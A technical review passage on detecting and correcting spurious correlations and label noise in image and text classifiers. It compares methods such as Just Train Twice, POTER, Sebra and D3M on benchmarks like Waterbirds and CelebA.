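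A validation set can also contain group information without group labels. Waterbirds on land make up roughly a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, compared with 1.2% of the training set, because the dataset's makers knew the cue and balanced the backgrounds. A model that classifies by background alone will misclassify many validation waterbirds, so its worst-class accuracy will be low. Someone who validates on a random part of the training data would not get this warning.

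Worst-group accuracy is also not always the right target. Yang and colleagues found that it rose as worst-case precision fell (precision is the share of a model's predictions of a label that are correct). A model that predicts disease more often could miss fewer patients in its worst group but give more healthy people false alarms.

### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) used published SubpopBench results to compare how the benchmarks rank the methods. The methods' accuracies on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA, and negatively correlated with those on NICO++. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer on balanced data, was best on Waterbirds but second worst on NICO++. In the SubpopBench results without any group labels, however, DFR was best on both,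 so how much the benchmarks disagree depends on whether group labels were available.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark. An ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and the benchmark should agree most with others that pose a similar problem. To compare the problems, they use

K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ERM model)].

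Both probabilities refer to the correct labels of the test group with the worst performance. The reweighted model is trained with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If K is large, removing the influence of the spurious correlation makes the correct labels much more probable. If K is near zero or negative, either the groups are hard for some other reason or reweighting does not solve the problem.

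K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI and −0.47 for NICO++. As a check, Bell and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32. They judge that MultiNLI fails the third requirement and that ImageNetBG, a data set of photographs with varied backgrounds, fails all three. High scores on MultiNLI and ImageNetBG are therefore weak evidence that a method deals with spurious cues.

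For a new data set, they recommend calculating K and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. This procedure gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight test data sets, though often by a small margin. On Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from different regions, it reached 59.25%, compared with 58.65% for the method with the highest average over all benchmarks. But calculating K requires group labels for both training and test data, so someone who does not know the cue cannot use this procedure.

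### A 2026 retest with very few conflicting examples

Delzer and Bender (2026) argue in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that most evaluations make tuning too easy by using validation sets with many examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. In their experiments, training and validation data were both scarce and had the same very strong spurious correlation.

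The data sets contained artificial or natural pictures, and each had two versions, one with the cue spread symmetrically across the classes and one asymmetrically. One example uses CelebA photographs with a watermark in the bottom right corner. The task is to tell whether the person is smiling, and the watermark is usually bolder if they are. Heat maps showed that the model used the watermark and sometimes ignored the mouth completely.

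Delzer and Bender compared five methods for correcting a model that already relies on a cue: group DRO, DFR and three that use explanations of the model's predictions. None ranks examples by loss, so the study does not directly test the methods in the earlier retests. All except counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) need group labels. CFKD reverses the model's decision on training pictures by making small changes to them, then adds the changed pictures to the training data.

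The researchers ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters heat maps showing the parts of each image the model used. SpRAy had difficulty with complex features and very small groups. The explanation-based methods generally did better than group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender, one of the researchers, helped develop CFKD, so an independent test would be useful.

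The findings on validation also apply to loss-based methods. Delzer and Bender report that tuning became unreliable because the validation sets had so few conflicting examples. Just Train Twice had earlier lost accuracy on Waterbirds when its validation set was very small.

### Where group information still enters

The results of these methods depend heavily on tuning. In the later SpuCo experiments, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. Methods that infer groups also took about 100 times as much computation to tune as the others, because each combination of settings requires a new set of groups and a new final model. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups directly before training the final model. This takes much less computation but requires a validation set with group labels.

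The table lists where group information enters several procedures that have no group labels in the training data.

| Procedure | Where group information enters |
|---|---|
| Best ERM model in SpuCo | Worst-group validation accuracy decides when to stop |
| Just Train Twice, as first published | Worst-group validation accuracy decides all settings |
| SPARE, as first published | Validation group labels decide when to cluster |
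| Selection by worst-class accuracy | Nowhere, unless someone balanced the validation set by group |
| XRM | Nowhere; the number of changed labels decides the settings |

Loss-based resampling, a method from 2023, uses a ranking by loss to choose the data for retraining the last layer. DFR needs group labels to build its balanced data, but this method instead takes equal numbers of high-loss misclassified examples and low-loss correctly classified ones. If the network relies on the background, the misclassified examples should be mainly conflicting pictures and the correctly classified ones mainly aligned pictures, so the background predicts the label less well.

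Ranking the errors by loss has an advantage over Just Train Twice, which treats all errors alike. Selecting the examples with the highest losses first would pick the gull in the bamboo forest before a waterbird in front of indistinct water. It would also pick a mislabeled picture if the model confidently predicted a class other than its label.

The selection uses no group labels, but someone has to decide how many examples to take. Taking too many will bring in more aligned pictures that happen to be difficult, while taking too few will leave the last layer little data to train on. Choosing the number by worst-group validation accuracy would make the method depend on group labels again. Worst-class accuracy is an alternative, but it has the weakness it showed on CelebA.

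Even methods that use no group labels usually rely on an assumption about the groups. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) points out that they assume every combination of label and cue occurs in the training data. The paper tests existing methods on MPI3D, a set of images of simple objects with known attributes, using training data that contained every attribute value but not every combination of values. The methods did not improve on ERM.

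The same would happen if Waterbirds had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. A model that used only the background would have a low loss on every training picture. Early stopping, held-out scoring and resampling would have no conflicting examples to find, and a random validation set would contain none either. The shortcut would become visible only when the model was tested on a new combination of bird and background.

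### Benchmark scores and unknown cues

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model does on predefined groups. If the groups in Waterbirds depend on the background, a high score is evidence that the model does not rely heavily on the background. The model could still use a photographer's signature if the signature is equally common in all four groups of the test set or continues to predict the label there.

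*A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) introduced the UrbanCars benchmark and found that methods which reduced a model's reliance on one of the benchmark's two spurious cues increased its reliance on the other. Joshi and colleagues later improved worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by an average of 23% through careful tuning. Their validation set had labels for both cues, so the improvement is not evidence that tuning would help with an unlabelled cue.

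A good score also doesn't establish that the ranking found the conflicting examples, as the error sets of Just Train Twice showed. In the SubpopBench results, balancing the labels raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 57.6% to 74.1% without ranking any examples. *Decompose and Compose* (2024) argues that a high loss often reflects the complexity of the task-relevant part of the image, not membership of a rare group.

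To test whether a ranking helps people find an unknown cue, researchers could show inspectors the top of the ranking without telling them what the cue is, and count how many identify it. They would also need to include models that use no spurious cue, to see how often inspectors report one anyway. SpuCo and SubpopBench compare the accuracy of retrained models and do not include such a test. Delzer and Bender's use of SpRAy comes closer because it starts from the model's behaviour instead of known group labels, but they had planted the cues themselves, so they knew what to look for.

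## Label noise: when high loss marks a wrong label

A wrong label can raise the loss as much as a conflicting cue does. Under the imagined background-only model, a gull in a bamboo forest, correctly labelled "waterbird", has a loss of 4.15. A sparrow in a broadleaf forest has the same loss if it is mislabelled "waterbird".

The losses on the two pictures also change in similar ways during training. The network fits both pictures late because they contradict the rule it learns first. It can fit the gull either by learning about birds or by memorizing the picture, but the sparrow only by memorizing it.

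*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which up to 40% of the image labels people assigned were wrong.

### Wrong labels in the error set

Suppose 5% of the 4,795 training labels in Waterbirds were wrong, at random. That would be about 240 labels, the same as the number of conflicting pictures. If the top of the ranking consisted of exactly these two groups, about half the examples there would be mislabeled.

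The error set of the background-only model would be slightly smaller. About 228 of the wrong labels would be on aligned pictures and would move them into the error set. The other 12 would be on conflicting pictures and would move them out, because the label "landbird" on a gull in a forest agrees with the background. The table shows the same calculation for other noise rates.

| Wrong labels in the training data | Mislabelled pictures in the error set | Correctly labelled conflicting pictures | Wrong labels as a share of the error set | Same share, among errors labelled "waterbird" |
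|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 238 | 16% | 39% |
| 5% | 228 | 228 | 50% | 77% |
| 10% | 456 | 216 | 68% | 87% |
| 20% | 911 | 192 | 83% | 94% |
| 30% | 1,367 | 168 | 89% | 96% |

The last column is more worrying because landbirds on land are by far the largest group. Even at 5% noise, about 175 of them would be labelled "waterbird", compared with 53 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. Someone who looked through the high-loss examples labelled "waterbird" would mostly see landbirds on land.

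### Upweighting wrong labels

Just Train Twice repeated each error 100 times on Waterbirds. If it did so with this error set, the second training set would contain about 17,500 copies of landbirds on land labelled "waterbird" and only 3,323 labelled correctly. The second model would then learn to call a landbird in a forest a waterbird. In general, the wrong copies outnumber the right ones when

λη > 1 − η,

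where λ is the number of copies and η is the noise rate. At 5% noise, any λ above 19 is too many, and at 10% the limit is 9.

Published results show this kind of collapse. The table gives worst-group accuracy (in percent) on Waterbirds after researchers randomly flipped some of the labels.

| Method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
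| SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |

SELF (by LaBonte and colleagues), RAD and AFR all retrain only a network's last layer. SELF uses the errors with the highest loss, RAD upweights all errors, and AFR gives more weight to examples on which the first model does worse. The SELF and RAD figures come from Stromberg and colleagues. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the other figures, including those for Just Train Twice, which it reproduces from an earlier paper. The experimental conditions differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

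Guessing between two labels would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 7.6% or 2.7% means that the retrained model usually gives the wrong label in its worst group. SELF fails at the lowest noise rate because when an easy picture has a wrong label, the first model confidently predicts the correct one, which gives that example a higher loss than almost any other.

Stromberg and colleagues point out that mislabelled examples enter the error set even when the reference model resists label noise, because its predictions differ from the wrong labels. If a model classified every bird correctly, its error set would contain only mislabelled examples.

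Group DRO uses background labels but gives more weight to groups with high loss, and wrong labels raise the loss. In Stromberg and colleagues' experiments, weighting groups by size alone still gave 84.8% at 30% noise. Training their base network on correct labels also helped, but the result suggests that group labels protect a method better when its weights do not depend on loss.

CivilComments is an exception, where AFR's worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3% at 30% noise. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on the validation set selected nearly equal weights for all examples, because strong upweighting hurt performance. AFR also balances the two labels, which is most of what is needed on CivilComments.

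### Label noise and reliance on the cue

Wrong labels also reduce the training benefit of learning the core feature. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analyse a linear model with enough capacity to memorize its training data. The model can fit the data by using either the core feature or the spurious cue and memorizing the exceptions.

With n examples, a noise rate of η and a cue that matches the true label in a share γ of them, the core feature leaves nη examples to memorize. The cue leaves n[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη]. The difference is

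n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η).

In Waterbirds, relying on the core feature instead of the cue reduces the number of pictures the model must memorize by 240 when every label is right, by 216 at 5% noise and by 96 at 30%. Qiao and Low prove that if the core feature needs larger weights than the cue by more than a certain threshold, then with high probability the solution with the smallest weights overall relies on the cue. The threshold is the reduction in memorized pictures multiplied by the amount that memorizing one picture adds to the size of the weights, so it falls as noise increases. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.

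In Qiao and Low's simulations, label noise raised the error on the minority group much more than on the majority group. The practical importance of this effect is less certain. Several training methods that resisted noise in artificial data had no clear advantage over ERM on real benchmarks, and Qiao and Low suggest that reliance on spurious cues may be a smaller problem on those benchmarks.

### Self-influence

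Since the loss cannot separate the two kinds of example, some researchers have tried other scores. Self-influence is the effect on an example's own loss of leaving it out of training. Retraining a network once for every example would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect with

I(z) = gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

Here g is the gradient of the loss on example z, which determines the direction in which training on z moves the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set, and describes how much that loss rises when the weights move in each direction. The score is high when z moves the weights strongly in a direction where the loss over the training set rises little.

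Self-influence estimates how much a model's loss on an example depends on having trained on that example. It is a standard way to find wrong labels, because nothing else in the training set would lead a network to call the mislabelled sparrow a waterbird. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, tested whether it would also find conflicting examples, those whose spurious cue points to the wrong class. They ranked the training data by self-influence and took as many examples from the top as there were conflicting ones. The share of these that were conflicting was mostly below 25%.

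They attribute the poor result to the features that conflicting and aligned examples share. A gull in a forest still looks like the gulls over the ocean, so the network can partly classify it even when trained without that picture. This suggests that ordinary self-influence could distinguish the gull from the mislabelled sparrow, whose wrong label gets no such support from other examples.

However, Jung and colleagues wanted to find the conflicting examples, so they made the network rely more on the cue. They trained it with generalized cross-entropy and calculated self-influence after only five passes through the data. The table compares the precision of this "bias-conditioned" score with that of ordinary self-influence.

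| Data set | Conflicting share | Ordinary self-influence | Bias-conditioned self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 31.9% | 92.1% |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 39.4% | 82.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 63.3% | 38.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20.2% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.2% | 60.5% |

The new score was usually much better, but it was worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with the fewest conflicting examples. To get a purer selection, Jung and colleagues scored the examples with three networks that had different starting weights, and kept only those that ranked in the top 100 of their class for all three. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% conflicting examples, this raised precision from 13% to 46% but shrank the selection from 1,000 examples to about 200.

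On Waterbirds, 64% of the selected pictures were conflicting, compared with about 46% of the error set in Just Train Twice. Fine-tuning an ERM model on this selection and some of the remaining data raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%.

Jung and colleagues did not add wrong labels, so these figures do not show how the score would perform on data with many of them. The two conditions probably make the problem harder. A network that hardly uses the bird gives the gull no more support than the mislabelled sparrow, so both should score high. Comparing scores from early and late in training might help, since the gull's score should fall as the network learns about birds while the sparrow's stays high. That would work only if the network learned the core feature instead of memorizing the gull.

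### Learning curves and forgetting

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) also uses changes during training, scoring each example on confidence and variability. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, averaged over all passes through the data, and variability is how much that probability changes between passes. Both scores are fairly stable across different starting weights.

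Suppose a network gives the recorded label of the gull in the forest probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95 over six passes. Its confidence (the mean) is 0.46 and its variability (the standard deviation) is 0.38. If the recorded label of the mislabelled sparrow gets 0.05 in each of the first four passes, then 0.1 and 0.2, its confidence is 0.08 and its variability is 0.06, so the two pictures are easy to tell apart.

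The separation depends on when the network learns the core feature. If it never does, the gull also has low confidence and low variability, which puts it in the region researchers call "hard to learn", where there are also difficult but correctly labelled pictures. *Does VLN Pretraining Work with Nonsensical or Irrelevant Instructions?* (2023), which applied the method to navigation instructions, treats the regions as a guide to both difficulty and noise, so low confidence and low variability alone do not identify a wrong label.

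*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) measures how quickly a network forgets an example instead of how slowly the network learns it. The method splits the data into two parts, trains a network on the first until it classifies every example there correctly, and then continues training on only the second. The score for each example in the first part is the time until the network misclassifies it again.

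The paper proves that a linear model with more weights than examples eventually forgets both mislabelled and rare examples, but forgets the mislabelled ones much faster. It does not forget complex examples, meaning those from complicated distributions. In principle, whether and how quickly the model forgets an example can therefore separate three causes of high loss that a single ranking mixes together.

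The proof assumes that the second part contains no mislabelled or rare examples, but a random split of noisy data would leave some there. The proof also does not cover spurious cues. A rare bird on an unusual background may have little in common with the second part, so training on that part would barely change the model's prediction for it. But the second part contains many landbirds in forests, and training on them pushes the model towards predicting "landbird" for the gull in the forest. The model might therefore forget the gull as fast as a mislabelled picture. Other waterbirds on land in the second part would slow this down, but they are only about 1% of the data.

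### Selecting examples without the recorded label

The most directly tested fixes either avoid using the recorded label or compare it with other information. END, the method in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (2022), selects examples on which a reference model is uncertain, whatever their labels. If the model is confident that the mislabelled sparrow is a landbird, END leaves it out. It selects the gull if the conflict between the bird and the forest makes the model uncertain.

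This requires a model that uses both features. The background-only model makes the same prediction for the gull and the sparrow, so it is equally uncertain about both. END's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 82.8% without added noise to 81.8% at 30% noise, but other methods do better when there is little noise.

### Correcting labels by their neighbours

Stromberg and colleagues correct the labels before using RAD or SELF. They find each example's k nearest neighbours, using the features that a trained network computes just before its last layer, and replace the example's label with the majority label among those neighbours. One round corrected most of the wrong labels.

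The vote works well when errors are random and neighbours belong to the same class. If each neighbour has a 20% chance of a wrong label, the majority of five is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 21 about 0.1% of the time. Noisier data therefore need more neighbours. But too many neighbours can do harm in data like Colored MNIST, where a class consists of several small clusters, because some of the neighbours then belong to the other class.

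The correction could also wrongly relabel the minority-group examples that RAD is meant to find. If the features mostly describe the background, the gull's neighbours are landbirds in forests, and the vote changes its correct label to "landbird". This was less likely in the experiments, because Stromberg and colleagues took the retraining data from the Waterbirds validation set, which has balanced backgrounds.

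They also used a base network trained on correct labels. When Jo and colleagues added noise to the whole training process, label spreading with RAD had much lower worst-group accuracy at 30% noise, as the table shows.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| END | 82.8% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Label spreading with RAD, Stromberg and colleagues | 90.9% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 79.5% |
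| Label spreading with RAD, Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| Optimal-transport reweighting | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

### Comparing the data with trusted examples

The last row is Jo and colleagues' own method, POTER, which does not use a reference model's loss at all. It compares the training data with a small reference set that has correct class and group labels. Optimal transport is the cheapest way to move one collection of points onto another, where the cost here is the squared distance between the features of two pictures. The method has four steps:

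1. Compute the features of every picture with a network that has not trained on the task.
2. Within each recorded class, find the cheapest way to move the training pictures onto the reference pictures.
3. Calculate each training picture's potential f, which measures how much the total cost would change if that picture counted for more.
4. Give the picture a weight proportional to exp(−f/τ), then train one model with these weights.

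The constant τ controls how unequal the weights are. A picture's potential is high if it is unlike the reference pictures or if the training set already has too many like it. POTER gives the sparrow labelled "waterbird" a low weight because it looks little like real waterbirds. The gull gets a high weight because it resembles the reference waterbirds on land.

On Waterbirds without added noise, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 means equal weighting. Replacing the potentials with distances to the nearest reference pictures reduced worst-group accuracy from 90.9% to 76.7%. A simple distance does not account for how many training pictures resemble the same few reference pictures.

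The reference set for this experiment had 599 pictures, but about 60 were enough to reach 89.8% accuracy. Accuracy was still 82.5% after the researchers flipped 30% of the reference labels. Using the whole validation set without any group labels gave 89.3%, but Jo and colleagues note that its balanced backgrounds probably helped.

When all the noise was placed in the conflicting groups, with 60% of their labels wrong, POTER reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and label spreading with RAD only 7.5%, because a majority vote fails when most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong. A ranking by loss would have a different problem. The wrong labels would agree with the background, so more than half of the conflicting pictures would move to the low-loss end.

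POTER's advantage partly depends on choices that a user would have to make without knowing where the errors are. Jo and colleagues used only conflicting pictures as the reference when the noise was in the conflicting groups, but a balanced mix of conflicting and aligned pictures when the noise was in every group. They also tuned the weights by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A user would still need to know the cue or have a validation set in which the cue is uninformative.

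### The same data with different wrong labels

END, label spreading and POTER all use trusted validation data, and there is a simple argument that some extra information is unavoidable, because the same labels can be right for one task and wrong for another. Two people could use identical copies of the Waterbirds training set for different tasks. For the person sorting the pictures by type of bird, all the labels are right and 240 pictures conflict with the background. For the person sorting them by habitat, those same 240 pictures have wrong labels.

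If both people train in the same way, they get the same losses, self-influence scores and learning curves. No score that depends only on the inputs and labels can therefore correctly identify the wrong labels for both of them. Pezeshki and colleagues' pairs of Colored MNIST data sets posed the same problem.

The argument is correct, but random mistakes would almost never produce the second person's errors, which would fall on exactly the 56 pictures of waterbirds among the 3,554 with a land background. If the errors are random, the data do contain evidence about which labels are wrong, and a model that recognises waterbirds can use it. At 5% noise, about 95% of the waterbirds on land would still be labelled "waterbird", compared with 5% of the landbirds on land.

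An assumption about the errors can replace some of the trusted data if the model can learn the core feature from a few noisy examples. The assumption fails if the errors follow a pattern. An annotator who believes that terns are landbirds will mislabel all of them, and a model can learn this mistake as easily as a correct label. Hospital records that miss a disease in one group of patients have the same effect.

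A person who knows what a waterbird looks like can settle most of these cases by eye, even without knowing the cue. With 5% random noise and the background-only model, checking the 456 pictures in the error set, less than a tenth of the training data, would find about 228 of the 240 wrong labels. It would miss the other 12 because their wrong labels agree with the background.

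## Finding the examples that carry the cue

Checking the high-loss examples can reveal mislabeled pictures and pictures on which the cue fails. The pictures from which the model learned the cue mostly have low loss, because the cue gives the right answer on them. Several methods look for these pictures directly by measuring how strongly an example shows the cue, when a network learns the example, or how much the example adds to the errors on others.

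### Spuriosity Rankings

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sort the images of each class by how strongly spurious cues appear in them. They applied the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

1. Train a network on images with small changes chosen to fool it, which makes its internal features easier for people to interpret.
2. For each class, pick the five features in the second-to-last layer that contribute most to the network's score for that class.
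3. Show people the images that activate each feature most, with heat maps of the regions responsible, and ask whether the feature is core or spurious for the class.
4. Sort the images of the class by the average activation of its spurious features.

Before averaging, they subtract each feature's mean within the class and divide by its standard deviation, so that no feature dominates just because its numbers are larger.

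In the third step, people judge which features are relevant to the task, which a ranking by loss cannot determine. A feature that responds to flowers is core for daisies and spurious for monarch butterflies. Of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature, people judged 630 to be spurious, across 357 classes. For otters, one spurious feature was rippling water, so otters on land are at the bottom of the ranking.

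To measure a model's reliance on the cues in each class, Wang and colleagues take its accuracy on the ten validation images with the strongest cues and subtract its accuracy on the ten with the weakest. They call the difference the spurious gap. Averaged over the 357 classes, the gap was between 10 and 30 points for the 89 models they tested. Models tended to have large gaps on the same classes, and the correlation between two models' gaps averaged 0.69. This suggests that one network can be used to find cues that another relies on, at least if both learned from similar data.

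The gap is indirect evidence that the model relies on the cue. Otters on land might also be further from the camera or in unusual poses, which would lower accuracy even for a model that ignored the water. With ten images at each end, a single error changes a class's gap by ten percentage points.

The ranking was more useful than the model's errors for choosing retraining images. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five networks, using the 100 training images with the weakest cues in each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Random images from the same classes did not close the gap. Images that the original network had misclassified did not close it either, and they reduced overall accuracy more. The misclassified images probably didn't help because ImageNet has many similar classes, so most errors on it have nothing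 to do with a spurious cue.

In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the spurious cues were strong. For example, the body of a car is a spurious cue for the class "car wheel", but it is also the core feature of several classes of car. On average, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the car-wheel images with the strongest cues than on those with the weakest.

Many of these images show more than one object. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images in the top tenth of the ranking showed multiple objects, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth. An image of a whole car labelled "car wheel" would probably have a high loss even though it shows the cue clearly. This is the reverse of the pattern in Waterbirds.

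### Sebra: the order of learning

Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Sebra*, produce a similar ranking without human judgements. They assume that the harder an example is to learn, the fewer spurious cues it contains.

Suppose most cows in the training data stand on grass in daylight, and most camels stand in a desert at night. A network first learns to use the background. If the researcher removes the examples it has learned, the network learns to use the lighting instead. It has to recognise the animals themselves only after the researcher also removes the examples it can classify by lighting. The researcher therefore removes the examples with the most spurious cues first and those with the fewest last.

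On each pass through the data, the method does the following:

1. Give the next rank to every example whose recorded label now has a probability above a threshold, and remove it from training.
2. Order the examples within that rank by their probability, highest first.
3. Train on the remaining examples, multiplying each one's gradient by p^(1/β), where p is the probability of its recorded label and β is a constant.

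The multiplier is the same as in generalized cross-entropy, with 1/β in place of q. The main difference from *Learning from Failure* is that this method removes learned examples.

Kappiyath and colleagues tested the rankings on data with two known cues. The correct order puts examples that match both cues first, then those that match only the stronger cue, then those that match only the weaker one, then those that match neither. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

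| Ranking | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Order of learning in ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spuriosity Rankings | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Removing the learned examples accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary training. Without the multiplier, tau was still 0.79 on UrbanCars. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that Spuriosity Rankings did worse because a background includes many details, such as sky, terrain and light, and a few features capture only some of them.

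They then used the ranks to train a final network, which learned similar internal representations for images of the same class even when their ranks differed. Worst-group accuracy on the smiling task in CelebA was 65.3%, compared with 36.0% for ERM and 41.1% for the best other method for which they report it. On UrbanCars, it rose from 33.2% to 73.8%.

The assumption behind the method will not hold for every picture. A network might learn a clear picture of a cow on a beach before one of a half-hidden cow on grass. Kappiyath and colleagues also found that Sebra ranked mislabelled and unusual images in Living17 last, where the images with the fewest cues should be. Sebra ranks images by their cues much better than ordinary training does, but images appear at the end of its ranking for the same mixture of reasons that they appear at the top of a ranking by loss.

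### D3M: removing the most harmful examples

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, estimate how each training example affects the model's errors on other examples. Their method, Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), measures the model's output on a validation example as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label. It approximates this output by a sum with one coefficient for each training example. A negative coefficient means that training on the example makes the correct label less probable. The method has four steps:

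1. Train the model and use its gradients to estimate the coefficients for every validation example. Repeat this with 100 models and average the results.
2. Average the coefficients over each validation group g. Call the average for training example i τ(g)ᵢ.
3. Give each training example the score Aᵢ = Σ w(g) τ(g)ᵢ. The weight w(g) is proportional to exp(ℓ(g)), where ℓ(g) is the model's average loss on the group, and the weights add up to 1.
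4. Remove every training example with a negative score and train a new model.

Suppose two groups have average losses of 2.0 and 0.1, so their weights are 0.87 and 0.13. The first group contains landbirds on water. A picture of a pelican on the ocean has a coefficient of −0.3 for that group and 0.5 for the second. Its score is −0.20, so D3M removes it, even if its own loss is close to zero.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. In CelebA-Age, the task is to tell young people from old, and gender is the spurious cue. AUTO-D3M is a version of D3M that doesn't use group labels.

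| Method | CelebA-Age | CelebA, hair colour | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 61.0 | 81.6 | 63.6 | 72.6 |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group DRO | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M did about as well as group DRO on three of the data sets and much better on Waterbirds. The comparison with Just Train Twice is less reliable, because Jain and colleagues got 63.6% with that method on Waterbirds, far below the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues reported with a larger network.

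On CelebA-Age, equalizing the four groups' sizes would require removing 30,000 training pictures. D3M reached higher worst-group accuracy by removing about 10,000, which suggests that some aligned examples do much more harm than others.

Jain and colleagues used CelebA's other annotations to see which kinds of examples had negative scores. Young people with grey hair and old people with stubble or bushy eyebrows had especially negative ones. Leaving out the five worst combinations raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Many of these pictures had labelling errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. The age classifier does not use the hair annotation, so that mistake alone could not mislead it. If the recorded ages are also wrong, D3M works partly by removing mislabelled examples.

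AUTO-D3M replaces the group labels by looking for validation examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest. It finds the direction in which the coefficients within a class vary most and splits the class along it. On ImageNet, this separated pictures of tench (a fish) with people in them from those without. On MultiNLI, however, Jain and colleagues inspected several directions and used their knowledge of the cue to choose the one that separated sentences with negation from those without.

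### Weak cues and hard examples

A very small number of examples can cause the harm. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured each picture's difficulty by the network's error on it after ten passes through the data. They drew a vertical line through 100 training pictures of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the data) and trained a new network. To test its reliance on the line, they added the same line to test pictures of another class.

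The network misclassified almost none of the test pictures because of the line when the line was on the 100 easiest pictures, but nearly all of them when it was on the 100 hardest. With the easy pictures, the network used the line early in training but later relied on the object. For a hard picture, the line probably remains the easiest way to reduce the loss.

Mulchandani and Kim found the same difference in text. They removed all MultiNLI sentence pairs that contained negation words, then added "never" to 100 of the 57,498 contradictions. Accuracy on test pairs from the other two classes, also with "never" added, was as follows:

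| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

The paper concludes that easy examples do not contribute to learning spurious correlations. The 12-point fall in the second row suggests that they do, though far less than hard examples.

A weak cue may also have no detectable effect on the ranking. In another experiment, the task was to tell men from women in CelebA photographs, and the cue was eyeglasses. The training set had 2,500 men with glasses, 2,500 men without and 5,000 women without. It had no women with glasses, so glasses never pointed to the wrong label in training.

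The men with glasses were spread evenly over the difficulty ranking. The network still learned the cue and was much less accurate on women with glasses in the test set. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on those women, but removing up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not.

In practice, someone without labels for the glasses wouldn't know which men to remove, so Mulchandani and Kim removed the hardest examples of every class. This worked for the glasses. It also reduced the number of dog sleds that a network mistook for skis, a mistake it made because both often appear in snow.

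### The opposite treatment for strong cues

Just Train Twice repeats the hard examples, while this method deletes them. Which is better depends on how strong the cue is. When the cue is weak, some of the hard examples carry it, and these do the most harm. When the cue is strong, examples that carry it are easy to learn, so most of the hard examples conflict with it. Deleting those would strengthen the correlation between the cue and the label.

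For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels and pruned only the hard examples in groups where the cue was present. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.1% to 92.5%, although a university announcement by Shipman (2025) includes the claim that the method works "without causing significant adverse effects".

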